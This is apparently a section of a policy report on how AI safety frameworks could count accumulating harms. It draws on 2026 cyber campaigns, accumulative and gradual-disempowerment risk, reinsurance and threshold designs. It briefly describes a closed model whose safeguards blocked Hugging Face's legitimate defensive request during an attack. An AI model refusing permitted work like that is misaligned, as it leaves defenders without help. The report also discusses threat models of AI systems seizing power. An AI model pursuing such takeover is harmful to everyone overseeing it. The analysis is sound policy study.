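For some of the autumn's attacks, it made no difference how high AI developers had set their harm thresholds. The 25 September campaign relied partly on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and the October campaign used DeepSeek with freely available agent tools. People can download DeepSeek's models and run them themselves, so even if Anthropic and OpenAI had cut their thresholds to a single dollar, attackers could have done just as much with their own copies of DeepSeek. The problem in these cases is which developers have adopted the thresholds, which may themselves be well designed.

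But the September attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so part of that campaign ran on a large US developer's product. This is a better example of a design problem, because Anthropic's framework has no capability threshold for cyberattacks and leaves ordinary hacking to the company's Usage Policy. The attacker still got some use out of Claude Code, so Anthropic's enforcement either missed the activity or acted too late to prevent it. Adding such attacks to the framework would help only if it led to better detection, which isn't guaranteed.

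The campaign that CrowdStrike documented exposes a different weakness in California's law. The law's cyberattack provision excludes attacks with meaningful human oversight, and CrowdStrike says a human operator oversaw the agents as they worked on many targets at once. This exclusion means the law could miss the case even if its threshold were the right size and covered the right companies.

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). The loss from this one incident was more than six times California's $1 billion figure, and it happened on the same day that Sygnia was turning companies away. The theft is evidence against the view that only an accumulation of small attacks could do serious damage in 2026. But a theft from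 one company needs only one response, so even a loss of that size doesn't create the queue that hundreds of smaller attacks would.

AI's part in the theft is disputed. Binance's investigation described months of preparation and the hijacking of an AI tool, according to a November report by Futurism. The security executive Ori Segal said that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). If he is right, the theft meets California's size threshold but probably not its requirement for what the model did. People planned and ran the operation, and a developer could fairly say that its model was one of their targets, an argument that would hold even if the size threshold were lower.

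The PHP flaws don't fit either kind of failure. Researchers used AI defensively, and the strain came from the number of organisations that had to act on the result. A misuse threshold wouldn't count this case, and probably shouldn't, since the likely alternative was to leave the flaws for criminals to find.

Tighter safeguards can also take tools away from responders. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July, the company first asked a closed model, one available only through its developer, for help with its defence, but the model's safeguards blocked the request. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, to help fight off the attack. If a developer responded to Black October by refusing more security questions, it might stop some attackers, but every response team that relied on its model would lose time in the middle of a case.

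## Can slow accumulation itself end in catastrophe?

Accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller harms wear down a society's ability to recover until it fails. The companies that Sygnia turned away in October may be back to normal by spring, but if each such month leaves them and the institutions around them a little weaker, a shock they could once have survived may eventually destroy them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024, published in Philosophical Studies in 2025), gives the fullest account of this risk for AI.

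### Two routes to the same end

Kasirzadeh compares two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control, leads to human extinction or to a decline from which humanity can't recover. Toby Ord has this in mind when he describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an equally permanent collapse.

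She treats the world as a set of connected systems, mainly economic, political and military. A disruption in one system spreads to others and may grow through feedback. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. In the decisive case, one AI reaches every system and meets no resistance. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disrupt part of the network. These disruptions reinforce one another, and each round of disruption leaves society less able to correct the next.

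The hypothesis depends on that loss of the ability to recover. Suppose a society can withstand any shock of up to 100 units, and each ordinary shock lowers this limit by 3. If people rebuild all 3 before the next shock, the limit returns to 100 each time, but if they rebuild only 2, it falls to 50 after fifty shocks.

Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of AI harms to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor but the total is dangerous. The comparison supports her argument less than it seems to, because carbon dioxide can stay in the air for centuries, while a hospital can often restore its computers within weeks.

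### The perfect storm

She illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". The name comes from the harms it combines:

- Manipulation: AI assistants deliver propaganda tailored to each person, and public debate becomes nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, small laboratories design deadlier pathogens, and people can't tell real messages from fakes.
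- Surveillance and erosion of trust: democracies adopt mass monitoring, and people change their behaviour because someone might be watching.
- Economic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs.
- Rights infringement: constant data collection leads to discriminatory profiling and self-censorship.

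Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Already unstable financial markets crash. Protests and riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Faults in AI systems spread to health care and communications. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

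Each step is imaginable, but the whole sequence may still be unlikely. If it had seven steps, and each had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all seven would be about 8%. At 50% a step, it would be under 1%. The hypothesis could still be more likely than this particular sequence, since other sequences could lead to the same end. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate a probability for either.

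### Is the trigger just another catastrophe?

A critic could argue that blacking out three continents is a single catastrophe by any standard, and that every framework with a cyber threshold is already meant to prevent something like it. The two hypotheses would then differ only in how much had gone wrong before the attack.

As a criticism of the MISTER story, this seems right to me to press, but Kasirzadeh's general argument needs only a modest trigger.

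A weakened society can fall to a shock that a healthy one would survive. Suppose shocks half as large are twice as common. If the largest shock a society can survive drops from 100 to 50, it will meet a fatal shock twice as often, and if the limit drops to 10, ten times as often. Preventing one particular trigger then achieves little, because another will soon arrive. Slow accumulation still only sets up the catastrophe, but it can determine whether anyone survives.

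### Would the collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh answers two other objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly harm can spread, but not that it would last. Most countries' economies recovered, and the same connections carried vaccines and money. Recovery from a worldwide collapse might take generations, but she doesn't explain why it would never happen.

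The other objection is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because it makes the model more realistic and shows what to monitor. But a realistic model is little use for forecasting until someone can specify which observations would contradict it. She acknowledges this gap and lists thresholds, formal models of feedback and methods of quantification as future work. She also writes that there is "no inherent reason" to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be so, but not knowing how probable either hypothesis is doesn't justify treating them as equally probable.

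The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) offers a better account of permanence in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will interact to do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and that the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

In his account, the harms interact because some of them reduce society's capacity to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Dealing with attacks and accidents uses up staff and money, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to fix problems they don't feel, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problems are. Of these effects, only the drain on staff and money is overload in the sense used in the hospital studies. The others could build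 up for years without making queues longer.

Bales then describes three ways this could end:

1. A few people, companies or states gain extreme power and use it to stay in control.
2. Competition pushes institutions to hand most decisions to AI systems, which pursue narrow interests or crude targets such as GDP.
3. AI systems seize power from a society too divided and weak to stop them.

Extreme concentration of power has a mechanism for lasting that the MISTER collapse lacks, because a dictatorship with autonomous weapons can prevent a revolution, while a blackout does nothing to prevent repairs. The third ending, however, is a decisive catastrophe that accumulated harm has made easier to bring about.

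Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to investigate, as NASA investigates ways a mission could fail. He deliberately leaves out most of what might go right, though he notes that dramatic accidents could lead to careful regulation. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but it can't show how likely they are, because that depends on what he leaves out.

### Why a warning might not come in time

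The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne asked how humanity might survive AI, and described four "survival stories". Technical limits might stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity, society might ban dangerous systems, the systems might have goals that leave people unharmed, or people might reliably keep the systems safe.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to challenge two of these stories. Technical limits don't remove accumulative risk, because the widespread use of weaker AI could still make institutions fragile. A ban may also come too late. Cappelen and his co-authors think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban, but a system can absorb accidents until shortly before it fails.

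Her example is the financial crisis of 2008. Over decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble didn't lead to stricter rules. When reserves across the system were low enough, a shock that banks could once have absorbed spread through all of them. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock, partly so they don't have to wait for a real one.

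The crisis is a good example of hidden fragility but not of irreversible collapse, because governments rescued banks and economies eventually grew again.

Vredenburgh also finds a problem in the precautionary principle, which roughly tells decision-makers to avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. Suppose a regulator would block any use of AI that added at least one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and each of 500 new uses adds a hundredth of a point. The regulator would approve every use, even though together they would raise the risk by about five points. A single-incident test would also miss this kind of accumulation.

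### Losing influence without a crisis

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route to catastrophe without an overload or a trigger. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because these systems need people to function. Voting and consumer choice give people explicit influence over these systems. The need for human workers, taxpayers and soldiers gives people a less visible influence, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more.

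In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and companies have less of this reason to serve human customers. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less need for educated, cooperative citizens, and one with automated police has less to fear from them. Culture could change too. Ideas that badly harm their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas.

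Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which fund themselves from oil or similar income and tend to depend less on their citizens. The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive oil wealth. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and staff the government, and a fully automated state might not.

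"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but have little say over where the economy goes. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

One obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI profits and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then come to depend on the state for their income at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. A country could also restrict AI, but it might fall behind countries that didn't. These objections show why a remedy might fail, but they don't rule out every remedy. For instance, a democracy could set up payments while voters still had the power to protect them.

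In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing societies that slide towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In his view, they include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that slows the process. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and recent union action against the use of AI in creative work. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths because their institutions differ so much.

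The charge of passivity is somewhat unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest and argue that AI surveillance could let a state stop it early. The example of the Luddites isn't very reassuring either, since their resistance didn't get rid of the machines. Jedlička's point about different countries is stronger, because a "global and permanent" loss of influence requires much the same outcome in every major power. He accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

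There are few estimates of the danger, and they are personal judgments. Kulveit and colleagues don't derive a figure of their own, but they quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the remedy lies in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. A developer whose model passes every test for dangerous abilities could therefore still contribute to the problem by selling a useful product.

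### Harm from many acceptable answers

Harm could also build up within one person's use of AI. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, October 2026) argues that safety assessments neglect this kind of harm because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. It is a position paper and contains no new data.

They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant about conflicts with other people. Each reply is kind and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read any one of the early replies would find nothing wrong. Over many conversations, though, the assistant keeps siding with the user, and the user reveals more and more about their relationships and insecurities. A company could later exploit those details to steer the user's choices.

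A social media feed can consist entirely of permissible posts and still show someone a persistently narrow view of the world. Li and colleagues say the comparison with social media identifies mechanisms to investigate but doesn't prove that chatbots have the same effects.

The cited studies have mixed results. In one, three weeks with a flattering AI changed how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. In another four-week study, the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this may be because lonely or unhappy people use chatbots more. A third found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

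Li and colleagues have a good case for studying use over months, because a test of single answers can't detect changes in the user. But they don't show how such changes would add up to a catastrophe. To do so, the changes would have to be widespread, be hard to reverse, and weaken something society needs in order to recover, such as people's willingness to trust accurate warnings.

### Do repeated shocks weaken societies or strengthen them?

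Some archaeological evidence on societies under repeated strain counts against the accumulative hypothesis. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates to estimate human activity in 16 regions over 30,000 years and identified 154 downturns. Where downturns were more frequent, populations tended to withstand them better and recover more fully.

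Several things limit how far this applies to AI. The median downturn lasted 98 years, so a population could "recover" long after everyone who suffered the original shock had died. A population that disappeared completely couldn't have further downturns, which may make the survivors look typical. Riris and colleagues measure frequency by dividing a region's running count of downturns by their duration. Short downturns therefore count as more frequent, and they may be shallow just because they were short.

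*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) presents evidence on the other side. The study covers farming societies in what is now the south-western United States between about 500 and 1300, using tree rings to date the timber in their buildings. Construction collapsed five times, as people abandoned settlements and changed their architecture and pottery.

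Scheffer and colleagues looked for "critical slowing down", a tendency for a system to recover more slowly as it nears a tipping point. A disturbance that shrinks by half each year falls below a tenth of its original size within four years, while one that shrinks by 10% each year takes 22 years. When recovery is slower, each year resembles the last more closely, and fluctuations grow because old disturbances are still fading when new ones arrive. With random shocks of the same size, the variance of these fluctuations would be about four times as large at the slower rate of recovery.

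Both signs appeared in the decades before four of the five collapses. The researchers estimated that chance alone would produce such a consistent rise in year-to-year similarity about 0.4% of the time. Poor conditions for growing maize had also occurred earlier in these periods without causing a collapse. This fits Kasirzadeh's idea that a shock that is harmless to a resilient society can be disastrous for a fragile one.

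The fifth collapse, in the late 1200s, came with a severe climatic downturn and no clear warning of this kind. It was also the most dramatic, as the whole farming population left the Four Corners region. But they moved south and south-east and continued farming there. Scheffer and colleagues describe most of the collapses as transformations, which are far less severe than extinction.

Both studies can be right, because populations may learn from disasters over thousands of years and still become fragile over a few decades. AI could change institutions faster than either process, so neither study shows which effect would be stronger.

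### Recovery times

The most useful observation would be how recovery time changes from one shock to the next. Suppose a country's hospitals suffer three waves of cyberattacks of similar severity. If they need four weeks to restore normal care after the first, six after the second and nine after the third, the accumulative hypothesis gains support. If recovery gets faster instead, the hospitals are learning and the hypothesis loses support. Researchers would have to compare attacks of similar severity, because longer recoveries might otherwise mean that the attackers had improved.

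The hypothesis also predicts that damage in one system will slow recovery in another. For example, hospitals with the same budgets might take longer to recover from the same attacks in places where disinformation had reduced trust in health officials. If each system recovered independently of the others, Kasirzadeh's network of reinforcing harms would look much less likely.

The accounts of Black October mostly count cases and working hours, which can't show whether slow accumulation can end in catastrophe. The fall in FEMA's available field staff is more relevant evidence because it shows a shrinking reserve, but AI didn't cause it and hiring could reverse it. Even a long run of slower recoveries wouldn't show that a collapse would be permanent.

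Gradual disempowerment needs a different test, because hospitals could recover faster every year while people lost control of the government that ran them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A rise in either would show that institutions depend less on people, but it would support their hypothesis only if those institutions also became less responsive to people. For instance, governments that drew more of their revenue from AI might begin to ignore election results or cut services that most voters wanted. If voters could still remove those governments and redirect the money, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

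## How could frameworks be made to count accumulating harms?

Insurers face the same choice between counting single events and counting totals when they buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. As Insurance Business' *The fundamentals of catastrophe reinsurance for US brokers* explains, a reinsurer pays under per-event cover when the loss from one event passes an agreed level, and under aggregate cover when the insurer's total losses over a period, usually a year, do so.

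The single-incident test in California's AI law works like per-event insurance cover. Suppose an insurer has twelve losses of $80 million in one year, or $960 million in all. Per-event cover that starts at $100 million would pay it nothing, while aggregate cover that starts at $500 million, with a high enough upper limit, would pay $460 million.

Some insurers buy cover for both single events and accumulated losses. For 2026, Liberty Mutual bought $2.75 billion of per-event cover for losses above $1 billion, and $600 million of aggregate cover (Gallin, 2026). So a company with good records and its own money at stake counts losses both ways, but buys more than four times as much cover for single events. That ratio also depends on what reinsurers are willing to sell.

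### Why aggregate cover is dearer and harder to write

A reinsurer that sells aggregate cover with a low starting level has to pay in many ordinary bad years, so it charges more for the same amount of protection. It also loses more if it misjudges how often losses happen. Suppose losses of $80 million arrive independently and at random, six a year on average. If the reinsurer covers all annual losses above a total of $500 million, it should expect to pay about $69 million a year. If the true average is eight losses, the expected payment rises to about $174 million, two and a half times as much. With per-event cover, a third more events would raise the expected payment by only a third.

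Reinsurers have made this kind of mistake. The broker Gallagher Re says in Insurance Business' *The return of aggregate property reinsurance* that reinsurers' models of thunderstorms and wildfires were less developed than their models of windstorms and earthquakes, and that they struggled to anticipate losses under aggregate contracts. Persistent losses eventually made contracts that started paying out at low levels of loss unsustainable. Guy Carpenter (2025), another broker, says the amount of aggregate cover on offer fell by more than 80% in five years.

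In January 2023, reinsurers also raised the level of loss at which their property-catastrophe cover begins, which left insurers with far more of the cost of smaller, frequent disasters, according to S&P Global. Those costs can be large. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses* (2026) reports that insured losses from natural catastrophes passed $100 billion in 2025, even though no hurricane made landfall in the continental United States. That total includes the costliest wildfires on record, so not all of it came from small events.

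Even an aggregate contract may leave out the smallest losses. The insurer Zurich's 2026 contract covers most of the first $400 million of losses above $850 million, but has a $50 million deductible per event, according to the trade publication Artemis. If the deductible is subtracted from each loss, a hundred losses of $40 million would add nothing to the total that the contract counts, although they add up to $4 billion. An AI framework with an aggregate threshold would also need a minimum size, and whoever set it would decide whether a $15 million ransomware attack or a $2,000 fraud counted.

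### Six designs and four tests

There are at least six ways to make AI frameworks or laws more sensitive to accumulating harm, but none meets all four requirements of a good design. Such a design should rely on something measurable, link the harm to a developer who can reduce it, take effect before most of the damage happens, and not be triggered in normal times.

| Design | Can people measure it? | Can they attribute it to one developer? | Does it act before the damage? | Would it be triggered constantly? |
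|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate threshold on total harm | Roughly, and often late | Rarely | Only with forecasts | Yes, if set below the usual level of harm |
| Trigger based on responders' load | Yes, if responders share records | No | Partly | Yes, where staff are always short |
| Trigger based on reach | Yes for hosted models, poorly for downloadable ones | Yes | Yes | Yes, for every popular model |
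| Wider list of intolerable risks | For some risks | For some risks | In principle | For some risks, such as misinformation |
| Pooled incident reports | Yes, for harms that people report | Sometimes | Mostly no, except through near misses | Reports alone trigger nothing |
| Staged release | Yes, at each stage | Yes | Yes | No, but a strict condition could block release for years |

### Aggregate thresholds

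The European Union already makes banks and other financial firms add up small incidents. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), a firm must treat recurring computer failures or attacks as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Most firms must check for this every month.

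One of the criteria is harm to more than 100,000 customers. Suppose the same software fault locks 40,000 of a bank's customers out of their accounts in January, another 40,000 in March and another 40,000 in May. Each failure is below the limit, but the total of 120,000 is above it. If the failures also affected a critical service and got into the news, the bank would have to report them as a major incident.

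Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, similarly propose grouping AI incidents that share a technical fault, a model capability or a context, and then judging the severity of each group as a whole. They tried this on ten cases. Two groups of harms that looked minor one at a time reached the highest level of response. In one, people used the Grok model to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. For the other, which involved psychological harm, they drew on OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.

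That estimate also shows how hard the total is to measure. Some of the 500,000 would have been ill even if they had never used ChatGPT, so the number of users with symptoms isn't the number ChatGPT harmed. Gomez and colleagues' severity scale also had no good way to score distress or loss of dignity. When they applied its numerical descriptions strictly, neither group reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm.

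Grouping incidents by root cause also misses some cases of overload. If criminals attack two hundred hospitals and firms through forty unrelated flaws, the sixty response teams from the earlier example are as busy as they would be if every attack used the same flaw. A regulator concerned about overload would have to group incidents by who responds to them.

Harm can only be totaled after it happens, so a developer that wants to act earlier needs a forecast. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate one for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the average harm from a success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, and add up the results. For a publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, they estimate about $67.9 billion of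 extra harm a year. About 73% of that comes from common attacks such as phishing, where criminals trick people into giving up passwords or money.

This calculation counts the harms that a single-incident test leaves out, but its inputs are mostly the researchers' own assumptions. They chose how to divide the harm between common and sophisticated attacks, so the 73% isn't evidence that common attacks cause most of the damage. They also assume that AI doesn't help defenders. If AI prevented three-quarters of the extra harm from common attacks, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion. They start from $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year without AI, but that figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the result for the same model between about $14 billion and $136 billion.

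This wide range makes it hard to choose a threshold. Anterola and colleagues compare their total with the $1 billion in California's law, which they acknowledge is for a single incident. As a yearly limit, $1 billion would be only 0.2% of their starting estimate, so almost any popular model that was useful to criminals might exceed it. A limit of $50 billion would be more selective, but it falls in the middle of the range, so nobody could say with confidence which models were above it.

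They propose that developers strengthen their safeguards once a model can sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. They use the dollar estimate of total harm to help justify this capability threshold, not as the trigger itself. This seems a better use of such rough numbers than a limit in dollars.

### When the alarm never stops

Some harms, such as fraud, happen every day. Developers will soon ignore a trigger that any fraud sets off, but if ordinary fraud never triggers a response, nobody will notice when it doubles. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which compare fraud losses with a normal level and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer would respond to an unusual rise in harm or a change in who suffers it.

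Before anyone could set a sensible tolerance for accumulating harms, developers would have to agree on categories of harm and publish regular figures instead of occasional studies. OpenAI counts users with signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has measured conversations that could leave users less able to think or act for themselves, so their figures can't be added together.

A tolerance can also hide slow growth. If fraud rises by 2% a month and analysts keep updating the normal level, no month looks unusual, but fraud doubles in about three years. A fixed upper limit alongside the tolerance would prevent this. The limit could be crude, because it would only need to stop people from treating last year's level as acceptable.

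### Triggers based on responders' load

Another option is to measure how busy responders are. This is an extrapolation from hospitals and disaster agencies, which already track occupied beds and available staff. In autumn 2026, the nearest equivalent for cybersecurity was a set of interviews with firms that were turning victims away.

Suppose thirty response firms reported each week how many cases they had open, how long new victims waited, and how many victims they turned away. If the typical wait exceeded three days, AI developers would take steps they had agreed on beforehand. They might limit help with hacking to verified users, postpone a release, or give response teams free use of their strongest models.

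Firms would have to use shared case numbers so that nobody counted the same victim twice, and an auditor would need to check their reports.

Refusals are also a late signal, because waits lengthen well before a team is full. A trigger at 80% load would give developers some time to act before the longest waits began. But in a field that is always short of staff, the load might never fall below 80%, so the trigger would be on all year.

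The load doesn't show who caused it. Security firms could be overloaded because a government had stopped hiring, and developers might reasonably object to restricting their products for that reason. The best reply is that a restriction is justified if it would prevent harm, whoever caused the overload. Councils ban bonfires during a drought, although the people who light them didn't cause the drought. Restricting hosted models would prevent little harm, however, if most attackers were using models they had already downloaded.

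The closest published idea is in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley. The paper recommends setting thresholds partly by how ready society is to defend itself. A software patch is usually cheaper and faster than a new physical defence against a biological weapon, so the paper favours setting a firm threshold earlier for biological weapons and treating cyberattacks more flexibly. This reasoning looks weaker when maintainers have thousands of flaws waiting to be patched, and a measure of their load would show when that had happened.

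### Triggers based on reach

A small risk per person adds up to many cases when enough people use a model. If a model seriously harms one in a million of its users each week, it harms about one person a week when it has a million users and about 800 when it has 800 million.

The EU AI Act already includes reach among its criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The criteria include the number of registered users and whether at least 10,000 businesses will have access to the model. Raman and colleagues recommend that developers consider such figures when they estimate how likely a harm is.

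Reach is the easiest of these measures to use, because a company that runs its own model knows how many accounts it has before most of the harm occurs. But a very popular model would always be over the threshold, so reach can't work as an alarm. It makes more sense as a basis for standing duties. For example, a developer with more than 100 million users might have to publish monthly figures on harm and pay for an outside audit.

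The measure fails when a few users cause much of the harm, as in September 2026, when a single customer, a hacker, used agents to break into about 100 companies. The measure also fails for models that people download, because the developer can count downloads but not users.

### A wider list of intolerable risks

Raman and colleagues would change what counts as an intolerable risk. Their definition covers severe harm to public safety, human rights or the economy, including harm from "cascading, secondary, or simultaneous failures". Their eight categories include discrimination, toxic content and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. An early draft covered only malicious use, but they widened it after concluding from policy developments and workshops that gradual harm from AI in fields such as health care and lending was more likely.

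The scope of existing frameworks is partly a choice. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill at least 10,000 people or cost at least $100 billion. It calls this threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and accepts that frameworks could cover other unacceptable risks.

A wider list could catch discrimination, for example. If banks using a model approve 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, no single refusal looks wrong, but the ratio between the rates is 0.75. Raman and colleagues say that ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicate little disparity, so this one would need an explanation. A developer or bank could measure the ratio through regular audits, and could often trace the disparity to a particular model.

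Other categories are much harder to use. Some experts cited by Raman and colleagues say misinformation may already be at an unacceptable level, so a threshold for it might be crossed as soon as it was set. For economic disruption, Raman and colleagues propose a threshold for systems that could displace many jobs "without adequate mitigations such as distributed ownership or basic income plans". A developer can't introduce a basic income, so whether its model was tolerable would depend on what a legislature did. Some of their example thresholds also have placeholder letters instead of percentages.

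### Pooled incident reports

All of these designs would work better with shared records. Suppose five developers each investigate a new method of fraud only after seeing a hundred attempts to use it, and each has seen thirty attempts to use the same method. None of them would investigate, but an office that received all five sets of reports would count 150 attempts and could warn everyone.

For this, developers need common definitions. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote a set for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries:

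- An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of rights.
- A serious AI incident involves a death or a comparably serious form of those harms.
- An AI disaster is a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources".
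- An AI hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses count as hazards.

This wording suits accumulating harms in two ways. Perset and Aranda included "series of events" because smaller incidents could build up to a serious one. The wording also sets no minimum number of deaths; as in the older United Nations definition, whether something is a disaster depends on the people who have to deal with it. Two hundred attacks in one week could therefore be an AI disaster if they formed a single series. The definition doesn't specify what makes separate events a series, whereas the EU's rule for banks requires a shared root cause.

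The OECD followed this with *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), which has 29 criteria for describing an incident. If two countries record the same details, analysts can at least add up their cases.

Pooling information matters because a developer often sees the misuse but not the resulting harm, while a hospital or police force sees the harm without knowing which model was involved. Gomez and colleagues found that even records from every developer would not have revealed one of their cases, a set of Russian influence campaigns uncovered by intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors. A reporting office would therefore also need information from victims and investigators.

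Reports can support an aggregate threshold or a tolerance, but they don't reduce harm unless someone acts on them. A country could collect excellent records of a growing problem and do nothing about it.

### Release in stages

A developer can also limit accumulating harm by giving a model to a small or vetted group first, then widening access in steps. If security firms and software maintainers get it first, they have time to find flaws and build defences before criminals can use the model.

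Whether a model's cyber capabilities trigger any requirements depends heavily on the company's framework, as two models from April 2026 show. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity, added safeguards and launched a "Trusted Access" programme. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview's result triggered no requirement under it, though Anthropic could still choose to restrict access.

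By Anterola and colleagues' estimates, expected harm under a restricted release would have to be about 1.5% of its level under public access to fall below $1 billion a year. Nobody has shown that any access programme achieves this. An auditor checking this would need to know how often criminals get through identity checks, steal approved accounts or use prompts to bypass a model's safeguards.

Developers can use staged release to count accumulating harms if they base each expansion on what happened in the previous stage. Suppose a developer gives a model to 1% of its intended users and finds three serious cases in a month. If later users behave the same way, full release would lead to about 300 cases a month. If responders can handle only 150 more cases a month, the developer should fix the problem or wait.

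Early users make a system look safer than it is, especially if the developer has vetted them. The first stage can reveal a severe problem, but it includes too few users to rule out a moderate one. Even if the first 1% of users produced no cases in a month, the true rate among them could be as high as three a month, with 95% confidence, which would mean up to 300 a month at full release.

Timing a release to defenders' progress would be harder still. If a developer waited for maintainers to fix 80% of the flaws its model had found, it might take years, given the backlog in Anthropic's public ledger. A better condition might cover only the most dangerous flaws and have a deadline. A developer that publishes its model's weights also can't return to an earlier stage of release, because it can't recall the copies.

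### Would a lower bar dilute attention?

OpenAI argues for a high bar because common harms would otherwise take attention from catastrophes. This is a good reason not to attach the strongest measures to a low threshold. Few people would want a company to halt development because fraud had risen by 10%.

But crossing a threshold can have milder consequences. A bank that exceeds the EU's limit has to report the incident but doesn't have to close. Raman and colleagues similarly say that some of their thresholds should lead to closer risk management without halting development. A developer could add an analyst at the lowest threshold, tighten access at the next, and delay release only at the highest.

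A more serious danger is that people will neglect the harms they can't count in favor of those they can. Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons and found too little evidence to propose a numerical limit. If a company ranked its risks only by estimated yearly losses, it would list phishing at billions of dollars and might have no figure for a pandemic. An aggregate threshold should therefore supplement the existing thresholds rather than replace them, much as Liberty Mutual buys both kinds of cover.

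### What a company can do alone

No developer can see the total harm from AI, so a company can't police a national limit by itself, but it can count its own share. Without a new law, it could start grouping its incidents by cause, estimating a model's yearly harm before release, setting duties that grow with the number of users, auditing for discrimination and releasing models in stages.

An office adding up losses would need a rule for harms that involve more than one company's model. The September attacker, for example, used both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. For an early warning, the office could count the full loss against both companies, since a little double counting does no harm. That would be unfair if the total were used to set a fine, and a court would want evidence of what each model had contributed.

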